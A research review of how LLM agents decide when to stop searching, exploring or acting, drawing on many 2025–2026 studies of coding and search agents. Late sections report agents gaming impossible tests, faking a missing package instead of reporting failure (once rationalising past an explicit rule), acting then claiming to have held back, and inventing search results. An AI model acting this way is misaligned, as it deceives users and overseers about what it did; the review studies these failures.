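*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines the need for a tool separately for each model. A model needed a tool for a question if it answered wrongly at least once in ten attempts without one. By this standard, four small open models made the wrong choice about whether to call a tool on 26.5–54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8–41.8% of factual questions. Some called tools too often and others too rarely, and the same model could err in opposite directions on arithmetic and factual questions.

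The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether it needed a tool. When the model wrongly called or skipped a tool, the classifier's prediction was usually correct. Using the classifier to force or block tool calls cut Qwen3-8B's error rate on new arithmetic problems from 42% to 9%.

That shows the information was present, but not that the model had formed a belief and ignored it. A classifier can detect features that make a problem hard, such as the length of an arithmetic expression, even if the model never uses them to assess its own ability. The judgments in the failing-tool experiment are easier to interpret because the models stated them in words.

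Cheng and colleagues also asked the models directly whether they needed a tool. The answers matched actual need poorly, but in most tests the models then acted in line with them. Written judgments had no such effect in the running-count condition. One possible reason is that "Do I need a tool?" is about the action itself, whereas an agent that has answered "Was this result useful?" must still work out how many useless results should make it stop.

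### From failing search tools to code

The failing-tool results are reliable within their setting. The researchers chose their main predictions before testing them, and all nineteen predictions for a final set of 300 new questions held. The pattern also appeared on 292 claims from FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark. There the enforced rule raised success by 13 to 20 points, partly because a random guess is right half the time.

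Those failures were artificial, but in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) studied six agents on 830 difficult research questions without making the search tool fail on purpose. The agents found most of their evidence early in the run. Those that answered correctly stopped soon after finding it, while those that failed kept searching far longer and rarely found what was missing. The researchers estimate that a cap of 20 searches would have kept 86–92% of each agent's accuracy, assuming that the agent would have given the same answer when cut off.

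This fits the negative Δ, since agents in both studies stopped when they had found something, not because they had repeatedly found nothing. But Liu, Mao and colleagues didn't record the agents' judgments, so their unsuccessful agents may have believed they were making progress.

The closest evidence from coding is Chen and colleagues' study of blocked repair tasks, in which many runs continued after the agent had gathered enough evidence of the obstacle. The study checked whether that evidence was in the tool results, not whether the agent had recognized it. The finding is consistent with coding agents failing to act on their own judgment, but it doesn't establish that they do.

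Useless results in a repository are also harder to interpret. If an agent is looking for the default timeout, a file that discusses timeouts without setting the default is still on topic, and finding five such files doesn't mean that the search tool has failed. In the failing-tool experiment, making the useless results on topic made the unaided open models somewhat more likely to answer after judging results useless five times, but they still did so on at most 23% of the questions.

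The enforced rule would need to end differently for code. HotpotQA asks about public facts that a model may remember from training, but a model has usually never seen a private repository. If the harness removed the search tools after five useless files and demanded the default timeout, the agent would have to guess. It would be safer to let the agent either answer or report what it had searched and what was still unknown. Chen and colleagues' escalation tool offers a similar choice, but the agent has to decide when to use it.

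## What recorded runs show about long exploration of code

Coding agents usually work longer on runs that fail than on runs that succeed. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared recorded runs of three agents on SWE-bench Verified and a related set of tasks, SWE-bench Lite. The study counted every thought, action and result as a separate step, so its step counts are higher than those in other studies.

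| Agent | Lite: solved, failed | Failed runs longer by | Verified: solved, failed | Failed runs longer by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 61, 80 steps | 31.0% | 54, 99 steps | 82.5% |
| SWE-agent | 158, 178 steps | 12.6% | 152, 180 steps | 18.5% |
| Prometheus | 87, 136 steps | 56.6% | 147, 221 steps | 50.7% |

Majgaonkar and colleagues suggest monitoring runs and stopping early any that are bound to fail. This would make sense if long runs were a sign that an agent had gone wrong, but hard tasks could cause both long runs and failures. In that case, a run's length would be weak evidence of how well the agent was working.

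### Comparing agents on the same task

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) covers 9,374 runs by 19 agents, built from eight harnesses and 14 models. Each agent attempted nearly all of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified once. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14.0% to 111.9%.

They then compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not. The relation reversed in this comparison, where agents that solved a task averaged 44.0 steps and those that failed averaged 39.6. The successful runs were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks, or 63%.

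Both results can be true at once. Suppose a careful agent and a hasty one each attempt ten easy tasks and ten hard ones. Assume that the number of steps depends only on the agent and the difficulty, and that the careful agent solves every task the hasty one solves.

| Agent | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average steps when it succeeds | Average steps when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 40 steps, 9 of 10 solved | 80 steps, 5 of 10 solved | 54 | 73 |
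| Hasty | 30 steps, 7 of 10 solved | 60 steps, 2 of 10 solved | 37 | 52 |

Extra steps have no effect on success in this example, but two comparisons suggest otherwise. Long runs look harmful when each agent's failures are compared with its successes, because most of its failures are on hard tasks and the failures are longer. They look helpful on the five tasks where only one agent succeeds, because it is always the careful agent, which takes a third more steps than the other.

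The same-task comparison of real runs therefore doesn't prove that agents should continue for longer, because stronger models may both take more steps and solve more tasks. To separate the effect of run length from that of model strength, researchers would need many runs by the same agent on the same task, and this dataset has only one run per agent on each task. Gao and Peng came closer to an experiment by limiting turns, which directly changed the length of the runs.

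Liu, Mao and colleagues studied agents that answer questions using search tools. In 48–64% of the unsuccessful runs, the agent never found a document containing the answer. The researchers call much of the extra searching a rational response to failed retrieval.

The coding evidence is also narrow. The bug reports come from only 12 Python projects, and the 19 agents used models ranging from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. The percentages could be quite different for newer models, other languages or work on new features.

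### Reading before editing

The order of an agent's steps predicted success better than their number. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that, across the 19 agents, those that made their first edit later solved more tasks (a correlation of +0.68), while those that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (−0.78). Agents that spent a larger share of their steps on validation also solved more (+0.50).

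At one extreme, an agent using Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately and solved 15.1% of the tasks. At the other, agents using Claude Opus 4.5 solved more than 78%, and one of them made its first edit after about nine steps on average.

These correlations come from only 19 agents, and they may arise because better models read more, test more and also write better fixes. Testing also isn't essential, since the agent Trae, using a model called Doubao, solved 78.5% of the tasks while spending 0.1% of its steps on validation.

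Agents also began in much the same way whatever the size of the fix. OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet, for instance, waited until about step 9.5 to start both small and large changes. Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that agents follow a fixed strategy and don't adapt to the task. That seems too strong, because another part of their study shows that the size of a fix is a poor measure of difficulty, and every agent took more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved. Agents may adjust how long they work to suit the task, even if they start the same way.

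### The right file and the wrong fix

Every agent failed on the same 55 of the 500 tasks. Twelve of these needed a change of at most ten lines in a single file, and human annotators had estimated that each would take less than an hour. Mehtiyev and Assunção read the runs of the best-performing agents on these twelve. The agent found the right file every time and edited it in ten cases.

In ten of the twelve tasks, the agent misjudged where or how broadly to make the change. One bug was in Matplotlib, a charting library that doubles a figure's resolution on some high-resolution screens. When a user saved the figure, the doubled value went into the file, so each save and reload doubled it again. The best agent understood the doubling and spent 61 steps trying to prevent it, editing four files that deal with displays. The official fix is three lines that restore the original value when the figure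 is saved.

The agent already had the relevant file, so a longer search for it would not have helped. Tracing what happens to the value between saving and loading might have helped, but the agent would first have had to suspect that its plan targeted the wrong place. Of the two remaining tasks, one required knowledge of the typesetting language TeX. In the other, the agent wrote a correct fix and then abandoned it partway through the run.

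Majgaonkar and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary failures. Among failed runs, 73–81% on SWE-bench Lite and 59–67% on SWE-bench Verified edited all the files that the official fix changes.

They also conclude that agents spend as long in wrong files as in right ones. They infer this because they consider failed runs similar in length on the two benchmarks, although agents missed the right file more often on Verified. In their data, though, failed runs on Verified were on average 23% longer for OpenHands and 62% longer for Prometheus, so the inference is weak.

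### Scoring a run at every step

Researchers can examine what the later steps of a single run added, which avoids comparing different runs. Cim and colleagues counted later steps from the first correct fix, a point the agent can't recognize. *Done, But Still Working* counts them from the first time the agent's own tests pass.

After its first passing test, the model Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands on average. Most of these commands ran more tests, wrote new test scripts or cleaned up. They accounted for 42% of the cost of runs with a passing test in mini-SWE-agent and 66% in SWE-agent. In mini-SWE-agent, 80–87% of these runs ended with the agent submitting the patch it already had when the test first passed.

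Whether an agent should stop when its tests pass depends on the model and the harness. In SWE-agent, which includes a review step before submission, the same model changed its patch far more often after its tests passed. These later changes repaired more patches than they broke, but for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the later changes broke more than they repaired.

Questions about code have no test suite to run, so Choi, Han and Lee (2026), in *JET*, had another model score agents' answers against a reference. They made the agents answer after every step. The agents used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B, and could take up to 30 steps. The average score of these forced answers levelled off while many agents were still exploring.

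Runs by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had the same pattern. The small models answered from the material Sonnet had collected up to each step, and their scores stopped rising well before Sonnet stopped searching. Their answers were scored against Sonnet's own final answer, which should have favoured the later steps. But an 8-billion-parameter model may be unable to use the details Sonnet collected later, so the extra reading may have helped Sonnet more than these scores suggest.

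### Repeated commands and repeated errors

An agent can waste effort by repeating its own work. In *TokenEconomizer*, a study from Microsoft and UC Berkeley, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such repetition in Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. They took ten SWE-bench tasks from each of six repositories and counted the tool calls that matched one from an earlier task in the same repository.

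The share of calls that matched the same repository's history was 14% on the second and third tasks and rose to 30% after at least five earlier tasks. Only 7% matched the history of a different repository, and these were mostly generic commands for setup and testing. The agent starts each task without any memory of the last, so it has to work out again how to run the tests or where the source files are.

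These are repeats between tasks, so they don't show that the agent reread files it had just read. The matching is also loose. It compares only the start of each shell command, or the tool and the file name, so reading different parts of a file on two tasks counts as a repeat. The researchers describe the result as an upper bound on what could be saved.

In 45 of the 60 runs, the agent got an error message that it had received earlier in the same run, and 51% of all the money spent went on steps after the first such repeat. A rule that stopped runs at the first repeat would have ended four successful runs for every failed one, because repeated errors occurred in 36 of the 50 successful runs and nine of the ten failures.

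### Reading without editing

Sometimes an agent collects information until it reaches a limit and never writes a fix. Majgaonkar and colleagues describe one such run, in which the agent Prometheus was working on a bug in Pylint, a program that checks Python code. Pylint was ignoring the user's list of files to skip when it searched folders recursively.

Prometheus couldn't reproduce the bug, but it correctly worked out that Pylint applied the list too late, and it planned to change the right function. It then read file after file to find out how the program's configuration options work, and hit a limit without producing a patch. OpenHands formed the same hypothesis, made one large edit and solved the task.

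Under the timeout formula, Prometheus should have tried the edit at this point. Testing it would have revealed more than reading another file about configuration, and even an imperfect patch had some chance of passing.

Extensive reading can also help. On a Django task, Prometheus studied how the project normally handles such cases and found a small fix. SWE-agent and OpenHands both reproduced the bug, then built increasingly complicated solutions to the wrong problem. Majgaonkar and colleagues report that Prometheus often failed by reaching its limits, but don't say in what share of runs this happened.

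### A crowded context window

Long exploration can fill the context window. In question-answering runs by Liu, Mao and colleagues, an agent called Tongyi-DR kept searching for an average of 15 more rounds after it had stopped finding new evidence. The researchers identify this as the main reason it ran out of context.

Compaction frees space in the context window but can lose decisions. In *Wait...what was I doing?*, an agent was working on an extension for Pi, a coding agent harness. Before compaction, it found that the extension could replace an internal function of Pi's terminal interface, and chose to do this. After compaction, the agent dropped the solution in some runs. In five of those, it kept insisting that there was no way to do this, even after it had come across the object that made it possible.

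Another run rediscovered the method but rejected it as "not a 'normal pi extension'". The agent had already settled whether the user's request allowed it. So compaction can cause extra exploration even when the facts are easy to find again, because the agent may weigh them differently the second time. These few runs on one task show how the error arises, but not how common it is.

Shortening tool results does not always lower the cost of a run. Li and colleagues tested Rust Token Killer, a program that condenses the output of shell commands before the agent sees it, on six repositories with five combinations of agent and model. It raised the cost in 12 of the 30 cases. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* gives a likely reason. When a terse result leaves out something the agent needs, the agent has to make more calls to get it.

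### Late distractors

An agent that keeps reading can also replace a good answer with a worse one. In the timeout example, it might open the changelog, find an old entry that gives the default as 10, and report that instead.

*JET* reports a run in which Qwen3-8B had found the relevant file by its third tool call. The answer it gave when forced to stop there scored higher than its final answer after 26 more calls. This difference could be luck, since scores vary between attempts. Average scores in the study levelled off without collapsing, so most of the extra reading was probably useless rather than harmful.

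Two experiments deliberately added distracting material. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) gave three tool-using agents extra, irrelevant records. When some of the needed evidence was missing, the extra records led each agent to make about one more information call per case, but did not clearly change how often the agents went on to act.

*No More, No Less* (2026) tested agents that work in a command-line terminal by hiding distractors in places such as code comments and command output, next to information useful for the task. The model MiniMax-M2.7 resisted 88% of the distractors unrelated to the task, 68% of those that matched the surrounding files and 50% of those written for the specific task. Many agents finished the main task but also acted on the distractor, so measuring only the success rate would not reveal the problem.

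That pattern matters for long searches in code because a text search returns files that resemble the question. Most of the irrelevant files are therefore the kind agents have the most trouble dismissing.

### Money spent on failures

In Li and colleagues' profile, the ten failed runs were 17% of the tasks but 32% of the spending, so the average failure cost about 2.4 times as much as the average success. Mehtiyev and Assunção report that the 55 tasks no agent solved took 12.4% of all computing in their dataset. Those tasks were 11% of the total, so they used only slightly more computing per task than average.

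According to *Done, But Still Working*, stopping every run at the ideal moment would cut costs by 73–90%. About half of the saving would come from stopping as soon as the patch was correct, and the other half from abandoning runs that never succeed. No agent could do this, because identifying the ideal moment requires hidden tests.

The number of turns is an unreliable way to tell failing runs from successful ones. In Li and colleagues' runs on Matplotlib, failures averaged 45 turns and successes 20, so a limit between the two could have separated many of them. On Sphinx, a documentation tool, failures averaged 36 turns and successes 31, so almost any limit that caught the failures would also have ended many successes.

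Agents can't reliably predict their own token use either. When Bai and colleagues asked leading models to do so for coding tasks, the predictions were consistently too low and correlated only weakly or moderately with actual use (0.39 at best). Human experts' difficulty ratings also didn't match token use well.

### What TokenEconomizer saves

Li and colleagues used their profile to build TokenEconomizer, a program that controls a coding agent from outside and learns from its earlier tasks in the same repository. It does three things:

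- It adds short notes about the repository to the prompt, such as which command runs the tests. A note goes in only after several earlier tasks have confirmed it, and the program drops it if later runs contradict it.
- It removes tools that the agent doesn't use. Claude Code offered the model 23 tools on every turn, and three of them accounted for 98% of the calls.
- It watches for failure loops. If a run has repeated errors, many errors close together or an unusual number of turns, a second model reads a summary of recent actions and judges whether the agent is stuck.

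The last part comes closest to a stopping rule. The turn threshold is 1.25 times the 90th percentile of the turn count in earlier successful runs. If nine out of ten successes in a repository took 40 turns or fewer, a run would count as unusually long after 50. The agent can continue past that point. If the second model classifies the agent as stuck with high confidence, the controller first prompts it to try a different approach and ends the run only if the trouble returns. Once a run reaches 125 turns, it ends automatically if it also has many errors, repeated errors and a lot of repeated editing.

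TokenEconomizer cut the average cost on 277 SWE-bench tasks by 18.4–30.9%, depending on the agent and model. The share of tasks solved rose slightly in four of the five agent-model combinations and fell by one percentage point in the fifth. Reducing the effort setting often saved more but lowered the share solved by 1.8 to 10.3 points.

The researchers also ran each part alone with Claude Code. The table gives the change in cost and the share of tasks solved:

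| Part in use | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% solved | 74.0% solved |
| Notes about the repository | −11.8%, 77.3% solved | −14.3%, 74.2% solved |
| Removal of unused tools | −13.2%, 74.3% solved | −17.7%, 73.5% solved |
| Failure-loop guard | −7.1%, 76.2% solved | −5.4%, 72.6% solved |
| All three | −23.6%, 76.0% solved | −30.9%, 73.0% solved |

The notes and the shorter list of tools produced most of the saving, and the guard produced the least. It was easier to save on each turn, or to keep the agent from having to rediscover some things, than to recognize a run that should end. The guard also used the benchmark's results for which earlier runs had succeeded, information that a user may not have.

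### Too little exploration

A long run can still contain too little exploration. On a Django task with a one-line fix, an agent using GPT-4 took 36 actions. It found the right file, then edited it repeatedly, producing 28 syntax errors, and never ran the project's tests. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet in the same harness solved the task in 37 actions. It read the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit and checked it several times.

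Mehtiyev and Assunção describe another pair, on the astronomy library Astropy, in which both agents took 32 steps. SWE-agent with GPT-4 edited the code at step 1 and spent the rest of the run on failing patches. CodeSweep with Kimi K2 read several files first and got a test to pass after its own series of failed patches. The agents in each pair used different models, so the early editing may be a symptom of a weaker model rather than the cause of the failure.

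In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured exploration separately from success, but they used text-based simulations of housework, science experiments and crafting, not code. They gave each agent up to 100 steps and no task except to learn about its surroundings. Its score was the share of a fixed list of places, objects and possible actions that it discovered. A small model, Qwen3-4B, then attempted tasks with a summary of what the explorer had learned.

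| Explorer | Share discovered | Change in Qwen3-4B's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 points |

Training on tasks raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 23.4% to 73.9%, but the share it discovered when exploring freely fell by a third. The training rewarded only finished tasks, so it gave no reward for learning anything the task at hand didn't require. A coding agent trained this way might fix familiar kinds of bugs quickly but do badly in a repository with unusual conventions. Opus 4.5 discovered nearly everything, so not all models have this weakness.

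When Ye and colleagues also rewarded exploration during training, Qwen3-4B's success rate rose further, to 77.2%. In failed runs, agents trained on tasks alone repeated themselves in 63.4% of their actions and looked for information in 1.0%. With the added reward, these figures were 24.9% and 7.5%. An agent that repeats the same failing action may therefore need to explore more, and a loop detector that simply ends its run would prevent further wasted actions without fixing the cause of the repetition.

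The negative numbers in the table don't fit the timeout formula, in which a useless look does no harm beyond its penalty. In these runs, the next agent did worse with a poor summary than with none. With only ten steps of exploration, even the agent trained to explore produced summaries that lowered the success rate, which Ye and colleagues attribute to noise from insufficient exploration.

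## Searching for facts that are not there

In most of the runs described so far, the agent had something to find. In the timeout example, though, the library might have no default timeout, or it might take the value from a server that the agent can't reach. Reading more files won't reveal the number in either case. The agent can only finish well by reporting that the value isn't there or that it can't tell.

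### What an empty search shows

Suppose an agent assigns probability *p* to the fact being in the repository, and each look has a chance *d* of finding it if it is there. (In the earlier formulas, *d* was the overall chance that a look settles the question. Here it assumes that the fact exists.) After *n* independent looks that find nothing, the probability that the fact is there is

*p*(1 − *d*)ⁿ / [*p*(1 − *d*)ⁿ + 1 − *p*]

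The numerator is the chance that the fact is there and every look missed it. The extra term below the line, 1 − *p*, is the chance that there was nothing to find. With *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.3, the numbers are:

| Failed looks | Chance the fact is there | Chance the next look finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 15% |
| 1 | 41% | 12% |
| 2 | 33% | 10% |
| 3 | 26% | 8% |
| 4 | 19% | 6% |
| 5 | 14% | 4% |

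Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, use the same update for agents that can search records, ask a person or do other work in the meantime. They prove that such an agent never needs more than a finite number of searches. It can stop once the chance that the next search succeeds, multiplied by the most that success could save, is no larger than the penalty for searching. In the timeout example, correcting a wrong answer gains 2 points and each search loses 0.1, so the agent can stop after five failures, when the chance of success is 0.043 (0.043 × 2 is less than 0.1). The best time to stop may come earlier, especially if the agent can ask someone. An agent with other work can do better by asking early, because the person can reply while it works.

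The proof excludes *p* = 1 because an agent that is certain the fact exists learns nothing from failing to find it. The formula still gives 1 after any number of failures. Users' requests can encourage this certainty. For example, the question "What is the default timeout?" assumes that there is one, and a bug report assumes that there is a bug.

The formula also requires the searches to be independent. If the agent runs the same query five times, the last four add no information, so the probability stays at 41%. Rewording the query may not help much either. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes an agent that ran twelve markedly different queries and got only 28 different documents in 60 results. In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a test of searching for research papers, the first search found about two-thirds of the relevant papers an agent ever saw, and about half of all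 relevant papers never appeared in any search. If a series of searches has only a 50% chance of finding a fact that exists, finding nothing lowers the probability that the fact exists from 50% to only 33%.

In work by Liu, Mao and colleagues, search agents often failed to find the evidence, and the researchers blame the agents' queries rather than the search engine. An agent should therefore favor a different route over another search of the same kind. If a text search for "timeout" fails, for example, the agent could start from the function that sends requests and follow the code from there.

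### When "it is not here" is a sound conclusion

A repository is a closed set of files, so a text search can cover all of it. If a search has a 99% chance of finding a fact that is in the repository, a single empty search lowers the probability that the fact is there from 50% to about 1%.

That calculation supports a narrow claim, such as "no file here contains the text `DEFAULT_TIMEOUT`", but the user asked a wider question. The setting may be called `max_wait`, the program may read it from an environment variable, or another package may supply it. If the value, assuming it exists, has a one-in-five chance of being in a form the search would miss, *d* drops to about 0.79, and an empty search leaves a 17% probability that the value exists.

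The search may also have covered less than the agent assumes. Many search tools skip hidden files and files that Git ignores, and a mistake in the search pattern can make a search return nothing. The agent can quickly test for this by running the same command for something it knows is there, and if that also finds nothing, the problem is the search.

Sometimes the code proves that the value is missing. If the function that sends requests sets no timeout, and the network package it uses waits forever unless one is set, there is no default timeout, whatever the changelog contains. Without such proof, the agent should report which places it searched and which it could not search, without concluding that the value doesn't exist.

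### Over-searching and its cost

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when models can search for answers that don't exist. Its test set, OverSearchQA, has 1,188 general-knowledge questions, half of them unanswerable. Some ask about the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some assume something false ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") and some leave out necessary context ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). The answerable questions are similar in length and subject. Nine models attempted the questions with and without a Wikipedia search tool, which they could use up to ten times per question.

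Xie and colleagues define over-searching as continuing to search after the results have stopped improving. They measure it with tokens per correctness, the total cost of all responses divided by the number of correct ones. The cost of a question is

generated tokens + 0.25 × input tokens + 500 × searches

and abstaining on an unanswerable question counts as correct. Suppose a model answers one question correctly at a cost of 300, then spends 1,700 on an unanswerable question and invents an answer. Its tokens per correctness are 2,000. If it had abstained on the second question at a cost of 300, they would have been 300.

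| Average of nine models | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers to answerable questions | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Abstentions on unanswerable questions | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| Tokens per correctness | 382 | 765 |

With a search tool, the cost rose for every model, but abstention got only a little worse for most of them. More than half of the total loss in abstention came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average, and Kimi K2 gained slightly.

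Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o4-mini from low to high didn't make it more accurate. Its overall accuracy went from 60.4% to 60.0%, while its tokens per correctness nearly tripled, from 517 to 1,492. As the limit on searches rose from 0 to 19, its answers stopped improving at about seven searches, but it kept getting worse at abstaining.

Abstention varied widely with the documents that a search returned. On unanswerable questions, six models abstained 16–20% of the time when every document seemed to support some answer, and 89–99% of the time when every document indicated that there was none. The documents may not account for all of this difference, because a question that many documents describe as unanswerable may also be easier to recognize as such. Only 13–22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. Adding ten artificial documents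 of this kind per question to the collection raised abstention by only 3.6 points. A prompt that presented abstention as a valid response raised it by 10 points and reduced correct answers by 1.5 points.

Evidence that something doesn't exist is probably scarce in code too. A changelog entry recording that someone removed the default timeout would settle the question, but programmers seldom write down what a program doesn't do.

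### Search tools that report a miss

An ordinary search engine returns its best matches even when none of them is relevant, so a failed search looks like a successful one. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested whether agents would stop if the tool reported that it had found nothing. For each of 557 factual questions, they hid the Wikipedia articles containing the answer. The tool then returned either its usual passages or a message that it had no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information. In a third version, the tool returned its usual passages, but the system prompt instructed the agent to answer "unknown" without supporting evidence.

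The table gives the share of these questions on which each agent abstained, averaged over the two sets of questions:

| Agent | Usual passages | Message from the tool | Instruction in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 94% | 19% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 100% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 57% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 3% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 4% | 21% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | 1% | not run |

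Haiku's abstention rate depended on the wording. It rose to 81% when the message also suggested trying a different query or answering "unknown". A mild warning placed above the usual passages had almost no effect.

Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered from memory instead. Even when the tool reported a miss, they were right on 39% of the questions. For Opus, the instruction in the prompt mostly replaced right answers with abstentions. On the first set of questions, its abstentions rose by 21 points, while right answers fell by 19 and wrong ones by 2. Answering after a miss would be worse in a private repository, where the model usually has no memory of the answer and can only guess.

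Search-R1 did even worse. In 72% of the wrong answers it gave after the tool reported finding nothing, its reasoning described a result it had never received.

An exact text search in a repository already reports when it has no matches. Tools that search code by meaning share the search engine's problem, and their misses are hard to detect. In Chandradevan and colleagues' tests, a language model filtering out irrelevant passages triggered the no-results message on 61–71% of the unanswerable questions, but also on 28–36% of the answerable ones.

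### Agents that should hold back

When an agent can also change things, a missing fact can lead to a harmful action as well as a wrong answer. Luo and colleagues (2026) adapted existing tests of online shopping, terminal work and question answering so that some tasks became impossible. In some, the instruction was incomplete or assumed something false, and in others a product or a prerequisite was missing. They measured whether agents stopped and how soon. According to Chandradevan and colleagues, agents in that study rarely stopped when there was no answer to find. Zhang and colleagues add that the study's fixed search budget sets a deadline, so some agents may have stopped because of the budget rather than the evidence.

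*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments, such as travel booking and file management. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail that makes it right to act in the first and wrong in the second. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

None of the 17 models reached 60%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4% and GPT-4o came last with 33.0%. On average, models were right on 80.6% of the tasks that required action and 59.1% of those that required abstention. A model that completed one task in a pair was no more likely to abstain correctly on the other.

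Agents were better at noticing a missing or broken tool (61% of pairs) than at noticing missing, ambiguous or conflicting information (40%). It made no clear difference whether the problem was visible at the start or emerged during the run.

The runs in which the agent should have abstained ended in four ways:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and refused or asked a question | 59.9% |
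| Held back but did not clearly refuse or ask | 17.8% |
| Went ahead without objecting | 19.7% |
| Went ahead, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

The last outcome is rare but dangerous. In one task, the user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing this out.

When the problem emerged only during the run, 74% of the agents that failed had already received the necessary information in a tool result. Similarly, in the failing-tool experiment, agents recognized that results were useless but usually kept searching.

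The benchmark has limits as evidence about coding agents. Language models wrote the tasks and environments, though human reviewers approved 94–98% of a sample of 100 pairs. Each model attempted each task only once, and few of the tasks resemble work on a repository.

### Retry, switch or abstain

What an agent should do after a failed search depends on why the search failed, which the agent often has to infer. If a command timed out, the agent can retry it. If a text search for a request timeout setting found nothing, it can run the program and measure how long a request waits. If the value is on a server it can't reach, it should abstain.

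Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, tried to train Qwen3-4B, a small model, to make this choice in simulated customer service tasks. They made tools fail at random and fixed in advance which response each task required. In some tasks the original tool would work on a retry, in others the agent had to use an alternative, and in the rest every route was blocked. Unlike real tools, the simulated ones never failed at random more than twice in a row, so an agent that knew this could conclude from a third failure in a row that the tool was blocked.

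The researchers also gave the model a memory, a prompt that listed alternative tools, rules for retrying and escalating, and estimates of how often runs had recovered from each kind of error. On new tasks with failures and the standard set of tools, the success rates were:

| | Without the memory | With the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| After training | 26.4% | 40.8% |

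The memory helped more than the training did. An agent with a reliable estimate of how often an error goes away doesn't have to infer it from a few failures in a single run.

These results cover only retrying and switching. The model encountered impossible tasks during training, but the researchers did not reward it for abstaining on them because they feared this would teach it to quit too soon. They also left these tasks out of the final test. OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.5 recommends ending a prompt with rules for "when to retry, fallback, abstain, ask, or stop", but leaves the developer to write them.

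### Impossible coding tasks

Researchers can test whether a coding agent will admit that it can't complete a task by giving it one that is impossible to complete honestly. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), the tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass them only by cheating. Leading models cheated often, and stronger models generally cheated more.

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) summarizes how different instructions affected GPT-5. Telling the model to stop and report conflicting tests cut cheating from 92% to 1% on simple tasks, but only from 66% to 54% on tasks in real repositories. When the model could also request human help, cheating on the repository tasks fell to 9%.

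Matter's own experiments are closer to a search for something that isn't there. The agent had to set up a repository so that its tests would pass, but the code needed a package from a private server that the agent could not use. If the tests passed, the agent had written a fake package or changed the tests.

When the prompt had no rule against it, SetupX, an existing setup agent running on Qwen3.5-Plus, wrote the missing package itself instead of reporting the failure in all 16 runs. With an explicit rule, it still did so in 15 of 24 runs. In one run, the agent quoted the rule and acknowledged that it should report the failure, then decided that writing the package was merely "providing the missing dependency that the project requires".

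Matter then built a simpler agent to compare remedies. The table gives the number of runs, out of 16, in which the agent faked the setup:

| Condition | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| The tool and a general policy against gaming tests | 16 | 5 |
| The same, plus a ban on replacement packages | 2 | 0 |
| A direct instruction to stop and report, with the ban | 3 | 0 |
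| Direct instruction and tool, with a report ending the run | 0 | 0 |

The reporting tool alone did not help, because neither model used it until also told that faking the package was wrong. A direct instruction alone was not quite enough for Qwen either. It faked the setup in three of 16 runs and kept working until the 60-step limit in the other 13. In the final condition, 15 of its 16 runs ended with a report.

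Both models set up a solvable repository in every run without reporting a false problem, although one easy repository is a weak test for excessive caution. The remedy's effect also depended on the harness. In Repo2Run, another existing agent, it made no difference until Matter converted the agent's actions to proper tool calls and replaced a prompt that kept urging the model to pass the tests. These experiments covered two models and two impossible repositories, so the exact counts matter less than the pattern.

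*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* tested five models on 200 tasks where the bug was missing because the official fix had already removed it. The models made unnecessary changes on 35–65% of the tasks.

For GPT-5.4 mini, the share of tasks on which it correctly left the code alone depended heavily on the prompt:

- The bug report alone: 60.5%
- An instruction to edit the code: 36.5%
- An instruction to reproduce the bug, then address it: 47.5%
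- An instruction to reproduce the bug, then fix it or abstain if there is nothing to fix: 88.5%

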